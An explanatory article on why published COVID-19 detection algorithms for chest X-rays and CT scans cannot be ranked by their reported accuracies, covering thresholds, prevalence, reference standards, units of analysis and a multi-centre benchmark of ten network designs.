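# Why COVID-19 detection algorithms tested on different datasets cannot be ranked, and what a shared benchmark would require

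## What does a COVID-19 detection algorithm do, and how is its performance measured?

A COVID-19 detection algorithm is a program, trained on examples, that uses a patient's chest X-ray, computed tomography (CT) scan or other data to classify the patient as having COVID-19 or not. From February 2020 on, research groups published hundreds of these programs. Most groups tested their program on data that only they held or had assembled themselves, and reported the results as percentages. Whether the programs can be ranked by those percentages depends on what each percentage measures and which patients were in the test data.

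### Why doctors turned to chest imaging

The standard test for the infection is RT-PCR (reverse transcription polymerase chain reaction), which a laboratory runs on a nose or throat swab to find the virus's genetic material. A result takes at least 24 hours, according to Cochrane's 2022 review, *How accurate is chest imaging for diagnosing COVID-19?* Testing kits were also scarce in the first months of the pandemic. Pham, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Big Data for Coronavirus (COVID-19) Pandemic* that most countries lacked them.

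RT-PCR also misses infected people, and the share it misses depends heavily on when they are swabbed. *Variation in False-Negative Rate* (Kucirka, Lauer and colleagues, 2020) pooled seven studies and estimated that the test misses everyone on the first day of infection, 38% on the day symptoms typically begin and 20% three days later, before the miss rate rises again to 66% by day 21 of infection. These estimates are rough (the one for symptom onset could be anywhere from 18% to 65%), but the pattern explains why doctors wanted further evidence when a feverish patient's swab was negative.

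Chest scans are quick, and many hospitals already had the machines. *Correlation of chest CT and RT-PCR testing for coronavirus disease 2019 (COVID-19)* (Ai, Yang and colleagues, 2020) compared CT with RT-PCR in 1,014 patients with suspected infection in Wuhan. Two radiologists who did not know the swab results called the scan positive in 580 of the 601 patients whose swab was positive, and the team proposed CT as a primary detection tool in epidemic areas. By then, China's national guideline had accepted typical CT findings as grounds for diagnosis, but only in Hubei province, and the next edition dropped them. Radiologists' societies elsewhere were more cautious. In April 2020 the Fleischner Society, an international society for chest radiology, advised against imaging for screening or for patients with mild symptoms, but accepted it for triage where resources were short (Radiological Society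 of North America [RSNA], 2020).

An X-ray is a single flat picture in which ribs, heart and lungs overlap. A CT scanner combines many X-ray measurements into a stack of cross-sections, or slices. Both can show pneumonia, but not the virus itself. The pneumonia typically appears as ground-glass opacities (hazy patches through which the blood vessels remain visible) and consolidation (denser white areas where fluid or cells have filled the air spaces). Of the 888 scans that the Wuhan radiologists called positive, 46% showed ground-glass opacities, 50% showed consolidation and 90% had findings in both lungs. Other viral pneumonias can look much the same.

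An infected person without pneumonia therefore has nothing on the scan to find. Cochrane's pooled estimates are that CT detects 87% of infections among people with suspected COVID-19 but only 56% among people without symptoms. CT also misses many early infections, which an early-warning tool would need to catch. *Clinical findings, viral load, and outcomes of COVID-19* cites a series by Bernheim and colleagues in which 20 of 36 confirmed patients had a normal CT in the first two days of symptoms. X-rays show even less. *Comparison of the Characteristics of Asymptomatic and Presymptomatic Patients with Coronavirus Disease* cites a Singapore study of patients with mild or no symptoms, in which 2% had visible pneumonia on the X-ray. An algorithm may pick up traces that a radiologist overlooks, but it cannot detect signs that are absent from the lungs. At best, an image-based algorithm detects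 COVID-19 pneumonia, which only some infected people have.

### From image to score

Most of these programs are neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic containing up to many millions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers start with a set of images, each labelled "COVID-19" or "not COVID-19". For each image, the network computes a score between 0 and 1. A training routine compares the score with the label and adjusts the weights to reduce the error, then repeats this over the whole set many times. In the finished network, the early layers respond to edges and lines and the later ones to more specialised patterns, as Mulrenan, Rhode and Fischer (2022) explain in *A Literature Review on the Use of Artificial Intelligence for the Diagnosis*. Developers don't have to specify what pneumonia looks like, and the network can use any pattern that correlates with the label.

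Few chest images of COVID-19 patients were available in early 2020, so most groups took a network already trained on everyday photographs and retrained it on chest images. Alghamdi, Amoudi and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Learning Approaches for Detecting COVID-19 From Chest X-Ray Images*, found this approach in 71% of the 34 papers they surveyed. Other groups used recordings of coughs or the results of routine blood tests. Their algorithms also produce a score, which is judged by the same methods.

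To turn the score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold. The algorithm labels every case that scores above it positive and every case that scores below it negative.

### Counting right and wrong calls

Suppose a hospital tries an algorithm on 1,000 patients, of whom 200 have COVID-19, with the threshold at 0.5. (The counts are invented.)

| | Has COVID-19 | Does not have COVID-19 | Total |
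|---|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm: positive** | 170 true positives | 80 false positives | 250 |
| **Algorithm: negative** | 30 false negatives | 720 true negatives | 750 |
| **Total** | 200 | 800 | 1,000 |

Four common measures come out of this one table:

- Sensitivity, also called recall, is the share of true cases that the algorithm detects: true positives / (true positives + false negatives) = 170/200 = 85%.
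- Specificity is the share of people without the disease whom it clears: true negatives / (true negatives + false positives) = 720/800 = 90%.
- Accuracy is the share of all calls that are right: (true positives + true negatives) / all cases = 890/1,000 = 89%.
- Precision, or positive predictive value, is the share of positive calls that are right: true positives / (true positives + false positives) = 170/250 = 68%.

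Sensitivity uses only the left-hand column and specificity only the middle one. Accuracy and precision use both columns, so they also depend on prevalence, the share of cases in the test that are positive. A program that called all 1,000 patients negative would have 80% accuracy here but would miss every positive case.

Accuracy also depends on how many classes a network has to choose from. Some networks sort images into COVID-19 and healthy, others into COVID-19, healthy, bacterial pneumonia and other viral pneumonia. Razzak and colleagues, cited by Alghamdi and colleagues, tried the same network design on both tasks and got 97% accuracy with two classes and 63% with four.

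Cochrane's pooled figures for chest CT are 86.9% sensitivity and 78.3% specificity, and for X-ray 73.1% and 73.3%. The X-ray algorithms that Mulrenan and colleagues reviewed reported sensitivities of 79–100% and specificities of 92–99%. These higher figures don't show that the algorithms are better, because the tests differed. Cochrane included only studies of people whom doctors suspected of having the disease, and excluded case-control designs, in which researchers collect the sick and the healthy separately. Most of the algorithm studies used a case-control design.

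### Moving the threshold

Take the same invented algorithm and the same 1,000 patients, and change nothing except the threshold:

| | Threshold 0.3 | Threshold 0.5 | Threshold 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (of 200) | 190 | 170 | 120 |
| False positives (of 800) | 200 | 80 | 16 |
| Sensitivity | 95% | 85% | 60% |
| Specificity | 75% | 90% | 98% |
| Accuracy | 79% | 89% | 90% |
| Precision | 49% | 68% | 88% |

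Lowering the threshold detects more infected patients but also produces more false alarms. The best threshold depends on the use. A ward trying to keep the virus out can tolerate more false alarms than a clinic short of isolation beds. Accuracy is a poor guide to choosing the threshold because it is highest at 0.8, where the algorithm misses 80 of the 200 infected patients.

Human readers also apply thresholds, though unstated ones. Ai and colleagues' radiologists in Wuhan had a sensitivity of 97% but a specificity of only 25%, because they called 308 of the 413 patients with negative swabs positive. *CT in relation to RT-PCR in diagnosing COVID-19 in The Netherlands*, a study of 193 patients, reported 89% and 68%. Part of the gap is probably due to how readily the radiologists called a scan positive. The Wuhan team note that radiologists at the centre of the outbreak were more likely to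 diagnose COVID-19 when they saw typical features. The patients also differed between the two studies, so the threshold cannot explain the whole gap.

Researchers can avoid choosing a single threshold by reporting performance at all of them. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity on the vertical axis against the false-positive rate (1 minus specificity) on the horizontal axis as the threshold moves from strictest to loosest. The invented algorithm's curve passes through the points (0.02, 0.60), (0.10, 0.85) and (0.25, 0.95). A perfect algorithm's curve goes straight up the left edge and then along the top, while guessing produces the diagonal.

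The area under this curve, the AUROC (often just AUC), summarizes it in one number. Joining the three points and the two corners with straight lines gives an area of about 0.93. The AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case receives a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. For example, if three patients with COVID-19 score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and four without it score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, there are 12 possible pairs of one patient with COVID-19 and one without. The patient with COVID-19 has the higher score in 11 of them, all except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

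AUROC does not depend on a threshold, so it is fairer than accuracy for comparing two algorithms on the same patients. However, it does not show how either will perform at the threshold a hospital sets. Two algorithms can have the same AUROC but ROC curves that cross, with one performing better at high sensitivity and the other at high specificity.

### Who decides which cases are truly positive

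Filling in the two-by-two table requires knowing which patients have the disease, and the method used to determine this is called the reference standard. For COVID-19 it is usually RT-PCR within a stated time window. Ai and colleagues, for instance, excluded patients whose scan and swab were more than seven days apart. Because a single swab misses some cases, a stricter rule described by Alghamdi and colleagues counts a suspected patient as negative only after repeated negative tests over 14 days of observation.

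The choice of reference standard can change the results substantially. Ai and colleagues reviewed the symptoms and follow-up scans of their 308 "false positives" and judged 147 to be highly likely cases of COVID-19 and another 103 to be probable cases. Counting those 250 people as diseased raises specificity from 25% (105/413) to 64% (105/163), even though the radiologists' readings are the same. The reclassification is itself flawed because it relied on the CT scans being tested.

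The algorithm papers have the same circularity. In 15 of the 23 studies that Mulrenan and colleagues reviewed, the label came from a radiologist's reading of the image. Only two studies relied on RT-PCR alone, and six used both. An algorithm that scores 95% against a radiologist's labels agrees with that radiologist 95% of the time, but the score doesn't measure how often it correctly identifies infection.

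### Training data, test data and where they come from

A network with millions of weights can nearly memorise the images it trained on, so its score on those images is a poor measure of how well it performs on new ones. Developers therefore divide their data into a training set, which they use to adjust the weights, and a test set, which they keep back to measure performance. Many also set aside a third portion to choose the threshold and other settings. Machine-learning papers call this portion the validation set, which is confusing because in medicine "validation" means the test itself.

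Internal validation tests an algorithm on data from the same source as its training data. A common form is k-fold cross-validation. Developers split the data into, for example, five parts and train the algorithm five times, each time testing it on the part they left out. The hospital, scanners and labelling habits stay the same throughout. External validation uses data from a different source. All 23 studies in Mulrenan and colleagues' review used internal validation, and seven also used external validation. The reviewers found an average sensitivity of 93% with external validation and 92% without it, and called this reassuring. But the two averages come from different algorithms, so they cannot show how much sensitivity any one algorithm loses on data from a different source.

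The source of the data also determines who can check a result. Anyone can download a public dataset and test on it, but outsiders can't obtain a private one, which belongs to a single hospital or research group. In Mulrenan and colleagues' tables, 10 of the 11 X-ray studies used public images, while 7 of the 12 CT studies used an institution's own scans and one combined such scans with public images.

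Hospitals had ordinary reasons not to share scans. A scan is a confidential medical record, and its file usually carries the patient's name, date of birth and hospital number, which must be removed before release. Ai and colleagues studied their own hospital's patients after its review board waived individual consent, but such a waiver covers a study and does not by itself allow the hospital to publish the scans. The hospital also controls the archive and can choose its partners. Pham and colleagues describe how Chinese hospitals supplied CT scans of more than 5,000 confirmed cases to a project in which a research arm of the technology company Alibaba designed the algorithms. Time was also short, and institutions rarely agree to share data as quickly as the Wuhan study was finished and accepted. Its last patients had their tests on 6 February 2020, and the journal received the manuscript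 on 21 February and accepted it on the 25th.

Public data also had problems. More than 85% of the papers in Alghamdi and colleagues' survey drew on a single collection, which Cohen and colleagues had gathered from online publications and websites. Mulrenan and colleagues suspect that images from such sources show extreme or interesting cases, which are easier to detect. Papers that used the same source did not necessarily use the same test set, because researchers typically merged several downloads into a dataset of their own and tested on that, as Pham and colleagues observe. Other researchers could try to rebuild such a dataset and run a rival algorithm on it, but for a hospital's private scans they have only the published percentage.

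## Can an algorithm reporting 98% accuracy be ranked above one reporting 83%?

In their July 2020 survey, Pham and colleagues described two CT algorithms that they could not rank because the groups behind them had used datasets with different numbers of samples. One had an accuracy of 82.9%, with 84% sensitivity and 80.5% specificity. The other scored higher on all three measures, with 98.27% accuracy, 98.93% sensitivity and 97.60% specificity.

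They were right not to rank the algorithms, but the number of samples is a small part of the problem. The larger problem is that the two groups were estimating different quantities. If one had tested on 100 patients and the other on 1,000 similar patients from the same hospital, both percentages would estimate the same quantity, and the first would be a rougher estimate.

### Two different tasks

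The 82.9% comes from *A deep learning algorithm using CT images to screen for Corona Virus* (Wang, Kang and colleagues, 2020), first posted on 17 February 2020. Their network had to tell COVID-19 from other viral pneumonias. According to the journal version (Wang and colleagues, 2021), the scans came from 259 patients at three Chinese hospitals. Of these, 79 had tested positive for the virus, and doctors had diagnosed the other 180 with typical viral pneumonia before the outbreak. Two radiologists picked representative images and outlined the diseased regions, which the network then classified. Every test case, including the negatives, therefore showed pneumonia that a radiologist had already found.

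This task is hard for people too. The team asked two skilled radiologists to sort all 745 test images, and they got 55.8% and 55.4% right, while calling every image negative would have been right 78% of the time.

The 98.27% comes from Ozkaya, Ozturk and Barstugan (2020), in *Coronavirus (COVID-19) Classification using Deep Features Fusion and Ranking Technique*. They cut 6,000 patches of 32 by 32 pixels from the Italian society of radiology's CT images. Half showed infected tissue and half showed none. Three networks already trained on everyday photographs converted each patch into lists of numbers. The team merged and ranked these numbers, then passed them to a support vector machine, an older and simpler kind of classifier, which got 1,474 of 1,500 test patches right.

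Ozkaya and colleagues mention only scans of COVID-19 patients as their source, so the uninfected patches probably came from those patients too. If so, the test included nobody without the disease, and the 97.60% specificity is the share of normal-looking patches that the program recognised as normal. It does not measure how often the program would correctly rule out COVID-19 in a patient with influenza.

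| | Wang and colleagues (journal version) | Ozkaya and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| **Question** | Is this pneumonia COVID-19 or another viral pneumonia? | Is this patch of lung infected? |
| **One case** | A hand-drawn region, from about 395 × 223 pixels | A patch of 32 × 32 pixels |
| **Source** | 259 patients in three hospitals | 150 CT images (abstract) or 53 (data section) |
| **Test cases** | 455 internal, 290 external | 1,500 |
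| **Share positive** | 21% internal, 24% external | 50% |
| **Accuracy from calling everything negative** | 79% internal, 76% external | 50% |

The small number of source images matters because each one supplied many patches, an average of 40 if the 6,000 patches came from 150 images and 113 if they came from 53. Ozkaya and colleagues used 75% of the patches for training and 25% for testing, and they describe no split by patient. Patches from the same lung could therefore have been in both sets, which would be leakage.

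Their own results also show that patch size affected accuracy more than the new method did. The method's accuracy was 98.27% on the larger patches but 95.60% on patches of 16 by 16 pixels. Each of the three networks, tested separately, also did better on the larger patches, by roughly two to six percentage points. On those patches, the new method beat the best single network by only 0.4 points.

### One algorithm, several published accuracies

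Even the lower figure in the example was out of date when Pham and colleagues published it. Wang and colleagues revised their preprint several times:

| Version | CT images | Internal accuracy | External accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 February 2020 | 453 | 82.9% | 73.1% |
| 11 March 2020 | 1,119 | 89.5% | 79.3% |
| 24 April 2020 | 1,065 | 89.5% | 79.3% |
| Journal, February 2021 | 1,065 | 89.5% | 79.3% |

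The survey quotes the February figures, although its reference list links to the April version. With the current figures, the gap between the two algorithms would have been about 9 points instead of 15. The rise from 82.9% to 89.5% doesn't necessarily mean that the algorithm improved, because the team enlarged the dataset between February and the March version. The later fall from 1,119 to 1,065 images is probably a change in counting, since the difference of 54 matches the number of images from 15 extra COVID-19 patients whose first two swabs were negative.

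Wang and colleagues report that the algorithm called 46 of those 54 images positive, "with an accuracy of 85.2%". All 54 were positive cases, so this figure is its sensitivity, and a program that called every image positive would have scored 100%.

Pham and colleagues also chose Wang and colleagues' internal result, which came from testing on the remaining images of patients whose other images had been used for training. On external images from two other hospitals, accuracy was about ten points lower in every version. Ozkaya and colleagues have no external result to compare with it.

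The external result contains an error that matters to anyone thinking of using the algorithm. In the journal version, the abstract gives an external sensitivity of 0.67 and a specificity of 0.83, while the results table gives them the other way round. The counts show which is right. The external test had 70 positive images and 220 negative ones:

- With the abstract's figures, the algorithm got about 47 positives (0.67 × 70) and 183 negatives (0.83 × 220) right. That is 230 of 290, or 79.3%, which matches the reported accuracy.
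- With the table's figures, it got about 58 positives and 147 negatives right. That is 205 of 290, or 71%.

The algorithm therefore missed about a third of the COVID-19 images from other hospitals, not a sixth. The April preprint has the same swap, and the team cites 0.83 in the journal version's discussion section as evidence of "relatively high sensitivity" for screening. The internal figures are also inconsistent, because with 95 positives and 360 negatives, the published sensitivity and specificity give an accuracy of 87% or 88%, depending on whether they are swapped too, instead of the reported 89.5%.

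The external accuracy also looks weaker given that most of the test images were negative. Labeling all 290 images negative would score 75.9%, only 3.4 points below the algorithm. Half the images in Ozkaya and colleagues' test were positive, so labeling every image negative there would score 50%.

### What counts as one case

Wang and colleagues counted regions and Ozkaya and colleagues counted patches, but a hospital diagnoses patients. The unit of analysis, meaning whatever a study counts as one case, can change the score of a single algorithm on a single set of scans. Chen, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep learning-based model for detecting 2019 novel coronavirus pneumonia*, reported results both ways for 42 patients at a hospital in Wuhan:

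| | Per patient | Per image |
|---|---|---|
| **Positive cases** | 11 | 636 |
| **Negative cases** | 31 | 9,369 |
| **Sensitivity** | 100% | 94.34% |
| **Specificity** | 93.55% | 99.16% |
| **Accuracy** | 95.24% | 98.85% |
| **Accuracy from calling everything negative** | 73.8% | 93.6% |

The model was more accurate per image, with about 115 mistakes in 10,005 images, than per patient, with two mistakes in 42 cases. Its sensitivity was higher per patient because someone with COVID-19 has many slices with visible damage, so the model can miss some and still detect the disease. Its specificity was lower per patient because any of the hundreds of slices from someone without COVID-19 could cause a false alarm.

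The model wrongly flagged about 79 of the 9,369 control images, or 0.84%, and each control patient had about 302 images. If a single flagged image were enough to call a patient positive, and false alarms fell on images at random, the chance that a control patient had no false alarm would be 0.9916 to the power of 302, or about 8%. The model would then call about 92% of control patients positive. Real false alarms tend to cluster, which would lower that share. Chen, Wu and colleagues used a stricter rule, calling a patient positive only if the model found lesions in the same quarter of the image on three consecutive slices. This left two false positives among the 31 control patients.

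The rule for turning results for single images into a diagnosis is thus part of the algorithm, but a per-image score does not measure it. The per-image calculation also included only 636 of the 4,382 images from the 11 patients with COVID-19, the ones on which radiologists saw lesions, so the score does not show how the model handled the other 3,746.

In the same paper, the model also scored 96% on 100 patients at another hospital, where all the controls were normal, and 92.59% on 27 consecutive patients, with the radiologists' reading as the reference standard. A ranking could therefore list this model at 92.59%, 95.24%, 96% or 98.85%.

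No fixed correction converts accuracy measured per patch, image or patient into accuracy measured per another of these units. Scoring by patient instead of by image lowered the accuracy of Chen, Wu and colleagues' model by 3.6 points, but raised that of Wang and colleagues' algorithm on the external data from 79.3% to 82.5%. Ozkaya and colleagues' patch results can't be converted because they give no rule for classifying a patient from patches. Such a rule is needed because even a healthy person's scan could contain hundreds of false alarms. A CT slice of 512 by 512 pixels holds 256 of their patches. If lung fills a third of the slice and the program wrongly flags 2.4% of normal patches, as it did in the test, a healthy person would have roughly two false alarms per slice, or about 600 in a scan of 300 slices.

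### Seventy models in one table

Reviewers who collected these results had to put them side by side. Chen, Ji and colleagues (2020), in *A Review of Automated Diagnosis of COVID-19 Based on Scanning Images*, listed 70 models from between 14 February and 21 July 2020, with the sizes of their training and test sets and their reported accuracy or AUROC. All three algorithms discussed above are in the table:

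- Wang and colleagues' February version is there with an accuracy of 73.1%, the external result. Pham and colleagues had entered the same version at 82.9%. The table gives its training set as 99 cases, probably patients, whereas the February abstract gives 217 images.
- For Chen, Wu and colleagues, the table combines the per-image accuracy of 98.85% with a test set of 42, the number of patients. No algorithm can score 98.85% on 42 cases, since one mistake gives 97.6% and none gives 100%.
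- For Ozkaya and colleagues, the table counts the 750 infected test patches as 750 COVID-19 samples. This makes theirs the largest COVID-19 test set of all 70, although the patches came from 150 images at most.

Prevalence in the test sets also varied widely. One X-ray model, which separated COVID-19 from normal images, had an accuracy of 99.01% on a test set in which 27 of 1,703 cases were COVID-19. A model that called every case negative would have had an accuracy of 98.4%.

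Chen, Ji and colleagues found that the X-ray models had an average accuracy of 94.76% and the CT models 90.13%. This surprised them, because a CT scan contains more information. They suggested that the X-ray models did better because they had more training data, an average of 4,185 cases against 1,417 for the CT models.

Their own table gives little support for this. The eight X-ray models with 160 or fewer training images have an average accuracy of 94.8%, and the seven with more than 10,000 have 94.2%. Most of the additional images did not show COVID-19. None of those seven models had more than 286 COVID-19 cases to train on, and two had 76 among 16,756 images. The median CT model trained on roughly 290 COVID-19 cases and the median X-ray model on roughly 140, though the table counts patients for some models and images or patches for others.

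Another possible explanation is that the X-ray models had easier tests. Separating COVID-19 from healthy lungs should be easier than separating it from other pneumonias, and the average accuracies are consistent with this. Among CT models with a reported accuracy, the five that Chen, Ji and colleagues list as separating COVID-19 from normal average 93.8%, and the other 11 average 88.5%. For X-ray models, the averages are 95.9% and 93.7%. The CT difference depends largely on two of the five models, those of Ozkaya and colleagues and Chen, Wu and colleagues, whose data are counted in patches and images. The remaining three average 90.6%.

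This division can't explain the gap between X-ray and CT either, because the easier task was about equally common in both groups (10 of 37 X-ray models and 5 of 16 CT models). But the division is crude, because X-ray models that sorted images into several classes usually kept healthy people as one of them, whereas Wang and colleagues had no healthy people. Easier tests are still the more plausible explanation, but the table can't confirm it because the models weren't tested on the same patients. The table also doesn't show that X-rays are better than CT scans for detecting COVID-19. Chen, Ji and colleagues noted that most of the datasets were private, and called a proper benchmark test set "vital for further research".

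### A systematic review of the field

The most thorough early check of this literature was *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, a systematic review by Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020). They searched for papers and preprints from 1 January to 3 October 2020 that used machine learning on chest X-rays or CT scans to diagnose COVID-19 or predict how a patient would fare. The peer-reviewed version includes 62 papers, but the detailed counts below come from the earlier preprint, which includes 61.

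The search found 2,212 papers, or 2,150 after removing duplicates. The reviewers screened the titles and abstracts, which left 415 papers, and then the full texts, which left 319. They then checked whether each paper described its methods well enough to assess. They judged deep-learning papers, which use neural networks with many layers, by the mandatory items of a reporting checklist for AI in medical imaging, and papers on older methods by a quality score. Only 61 papers passed. Of the 215 deep-learning papers rejected, 61% did not adequately explain how the developers chose the final model, 58% how they prepared the images, and 49% how they trained the network.

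A reader of such a paper can't tell how its percentage was produced, so they can't compare it with another paper's. The review therefore describes the better-documented part of the field, and the problems it found are probably more common in the rest.

Of the 61 papers, 32 used private data and 32 used public data, including three that used both. Of the papers with private data, 21 used scans from mainland China. The private data had better-documented diagnoses. In 23 of the 32 papers with private data, a positive RT-PCR or antibody test established who had COVID-19, and the reviewers rated the risk of bias from the diagnosis as low. They rated it unclear for 27 of the 32 papers with public data, because the developers had relied on the labels that came with the images. Making hospital scans public would fix this only if someone also recorded how each patient was diagnosed.

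The reviewers used PROBAST, a standard tool for judging studies of prediction models, to assess the risk of bias in four areas: the participants, the predictors (the information the model uses), the outcome (here, usually the diagnosis) and the analysis. Of the 61 papers, 54 had a high risk in at least one area, and the other seven had an unclear risk in at least one. The most frequent problem was the choice of participants, where 45 papers had a high risk and only six had a low risk. In some papers, for instance, the controls were children. Ten papers had a low risk in their analysis. Many analyses included too few COVID-19 patients, and 23 of the 37 deep-learning papers gave no confidence intervals, the ranges that show how uncertain a result is.

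Only 12 of the 61 papers reported a test that was actually external. In 47 others the developers used only internal validation, and in one they reported an external test without realising that the "new" dataset included the two they had trained on. Outsiders could rarely run the missing external tests themselves, because only 13 papers came with published code, and only seven of those included the trained weights.

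Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use, and they declined to rank them. The X-ray papers that used the two most successful network designs reported accuracies of 88% to 99%, and the CT papers that used older methods reported 76% to 98%. The reviewers cautioned against direct comparison in both groups, noting that the X-ray papers differed in their datasets, how they divided them and the number of classes. Comparison was also difficult because nearly all the papers that tested on a separate set of cases gave a sensitivity and specificity without the threshold that produced them. Only one stated it (0.5).

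The reviewers did compare two models' accuracies directly, but both came from the same paper. Its developers built a deep-learning model and a traditional model for the same diagnosis, and the traditional one was five percentage points less accurate.

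## How much do the patients in a test set change the score?

Patients affect a score in three ways. Prevalence changes accuracy and precision even if the algorithm's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Case mix, meaning how ill the positive patients are and what conditions the controls have, changes sensitivity and specificity. The reference standard determines who counts as positive. Two papers usually differ in all three and in their algorithms, so measuring the effect of the patients requires running the same algorithms on several groups of patients.

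Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, did this for ten published designs.

### The same ten designs on five test sets

The ten network designs had between about half a million and 87 million weights. The team retrained them all on 20,515 X-rays from the National COVID-19 Chest Imaging Database (NCCID), a collection from hospitals across the UK, so the results describe the designs rather than the finished programs in the original papers. They trained each design five times on different parts of the data, set every threshold at 0.5, and reported the averages.

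The team tested the designs on 824 NCCID X-rays held out of training, 11,204 X-rays from Leeds, and 852 from a hospital in Granada, Spain. They had excluded all Leeds images from the training data. They also built two subsets from the Leeds patients whose records showed whether they had non-COVID pneumonia. One subset leaves out the patients who had it. The other includes them and counts any kind of pneumonia as positive.

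| Test set | X-rays | Share positive | AUROC, worst to best design | Accuracy, worst to best design | Accuracy from calling everyone negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **NCCID** | 824 | 33% | 0.63–0.75 | 56–70% | 67% |
| **Leeds** | 11,204 | 16% | 0.65–0.78 | 65–75% | 84% |
| **Leeds, other pneumonias removed** | 1,451 | about 90% | 0.73–0.88 | 58–75% | about 10% |
| **Leeds, any pneumonia positive** | 3,948 | about 96% | 0.66–0.75 | 43–55% | about 4% |
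| **Granada** | 852 | 50% | 0.59–0.71 | 55–63% | 50% |

(The shares for the two Leeds subsets are calculations from the published results, and their sizes are the reverse of the published ones, for reasons given below.)

Many of the original papers had reported AUROCs above 0.90, but none of the retrained designs reached that on any of the five test sets. The best design overall, XCEPTION NET, had an AUROC of 0.71 in Granada and 0.88 in Leeds with other pneumonias removed. Changing the patients therefore moved its score by 0.17, while the gap between the best and worst designs on any single test set was at most 0.15.

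The order of the designs changed as well. Harkness and colleagues ranked them by accuracy, precision, sensitivity, AUROC and F1 (an average of precision and sensitivity that stays low if either is low), giving each measure equal weight. These are the ranks of six of the ten:

| Design | NCCID | Leeds | Leeds, other pneumonias removed | Leeds, any pneumonia positive | Granada |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
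| **XCEPTION NET** | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| **XVITCOS** | 6 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| **SSL-AM** | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 | 4 |
| **MAG-SD** | 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| **CORONET** | 4 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 10 |
| **RES. ATTN.** | 10 | 10 | 9 | 10 | 8 |

A hospital choosing by the NCCID results would pick SSL-AM, which came eighth on one of the other sets. The NCCID ranks look doubtful, because XCEPTION NET had the highest accuracy, precision, F1 and AUROC there and should have come first under the stated rule. Ranking by AUROC alone avoids this problem, and the ranks still change between test sets. XCEPTION NET then comes first everywhere, once in a tie, but SSL-AM goes from joint second on the NCCID set to joint last when any pneumonia counts as positive. Some of these changes are probably noise, since many designs with adjacent ranks differ by only 0.01 or 0.02, which is within the variation between training runs.

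SSL-AM's eighth place may be a good sign. When any pneumonia counts as positive, an algorithm scores lower for correctly recognising that a pneumonia is not COVID-19. Harkness and colleagues interpret the fall in SSL-AM's AUROC, from 0.74 to 0.66, as evidence that it was the best of the leading designs at distinguishing COVID-19 from other pneumonias. Consistent with this, removing other pneumonias from the test set raised SSL-AM's AUROC by only 0.05, compared with 0.10 for XCEPTION NET.

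### Prevalence

If *p* is the prevalence, accuracy and precision follow from sensitivity and specificity:

- Accuracy = *p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × specificity
- Precision = *p* × sensitivity / [*p* × sensitivity + (1 − *p*) × (1 − specificity)]

Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity, weighted by prevalence. Precision is the share of positive results that are correct, so it falls as the proportion of uninfected people in the test set rises.

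XCEPTION NET detected 65% of the positives in Leeds, and its accuracy of 75% implies a specificity of about 77%. Keeping those two figures fixed and changing only the prevalence gives:

| Prevalence | Accuracy | Precision | Accuracy from giving everyone the commoner label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 77% | 5% | 98% |
| 16% (Leeds) | 75% | 34% | 84% |
| 50% | 71% | 74% | 50% |
| 90% | 66% | 96% | 90% |

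In Leeds, calling every patient negative would have been right 84% of the time, more often than any of the ten designs. The designs' scores still helped distinguish infected patients from uninfected ones, since all ten had AUROCs well above 0.5. But the team had trained them on equal numbers of positives and negatives and left the threshold at 0.5, so XCEPTION NET produced about 2,200 false alarms among 9,452 controls. Raising the threshold would have brought accuracy up to about 84%, but the designs would then have missed nearly everyone with the disease.

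A drop in prevalence can also make an algorithm appear to get worse at a new hospital. Harkness and colleagues describe a marginal decrease in performance from the NCCID set to Leeds. Precision fell for all ten designs, from 0.53 to 0.34 for XCEPTION NET, but prevalence also halved. AUROC, to two decimal places, rose or stayed the same for nine of the ten.

Differences in prevalence also account for much of an apparent difference in precision between ethnic groups. XCEPTION NET's precision in Leeds was 0.73 for Black patients, 0.52 for Asian patients and 0.37 for White patients. In the test set, 52% of the X-rays from Black patients were positive, compared with 24% from Asian patients and 17% from White patients. If sensitivity and specificity were the same for everyone, the formula would predict precisions of 0.75, 0.48 and 0.37 from those shares. The algorithm's AUROC, which does not depend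 on prevalence, also varied by ethnicity, from 0.72 to 0.91, so it may not have worked equally well for all three groups. Harkness and colleagues suggest that the disease may have been more severe in some groups and therefore easier to see, which would be an effect of case mix.

### What the controls have instead

When Harkness and colleagues removed other pneumonias from the Leeds data, XCEPTION NET's precision rose from 0.34 to 0.98. Nearly all of this increase comes from the higher prevalence of COVID-19, though they count it among the clear improvements. They do not give the prevalence in this subset, but we can calculate it from the other figures. XCEPTION NET's accuracy was 75%, so 25% of its calls were wrong. If *p* is the prevalence, a sensitivity of 73% means that missed positives make up 0.27*p* of the subset, and a precision of 0.98 means that false alarms make up another 0.015*p*.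 Dividing 0.25 by 0.285 gives a prevalence of 88%, and the same calculation for the other nine designs gives 89–92%.

At a prevalence of 90%, precision would have reached 0.96 even if sensitivity and specificity had stayed at their values for the whole of Leeds. A program that called everyone positive would have had a precision of 0.90.

The calculation also suggests that the paper swapped the sizes of the two subsets. It lists 3,948 cases without other pneumonias and 1,451 with them, and Harkness (2025), in the doctoral thesis *From Shortcut Learning to Explainable Prediction*, repeats these numbers. But 90% of 3,948 is about 3,550, twice the 1,752 positives in the whole Leeds set, and removing patients with other pneumonias can't make a subset larger. Switching the two sizes resolves both problems. The subset without other pneumonias then has about 1,300 positives and 150 controls, and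 the other subset adds about 2,500 cases of other pneumonias.

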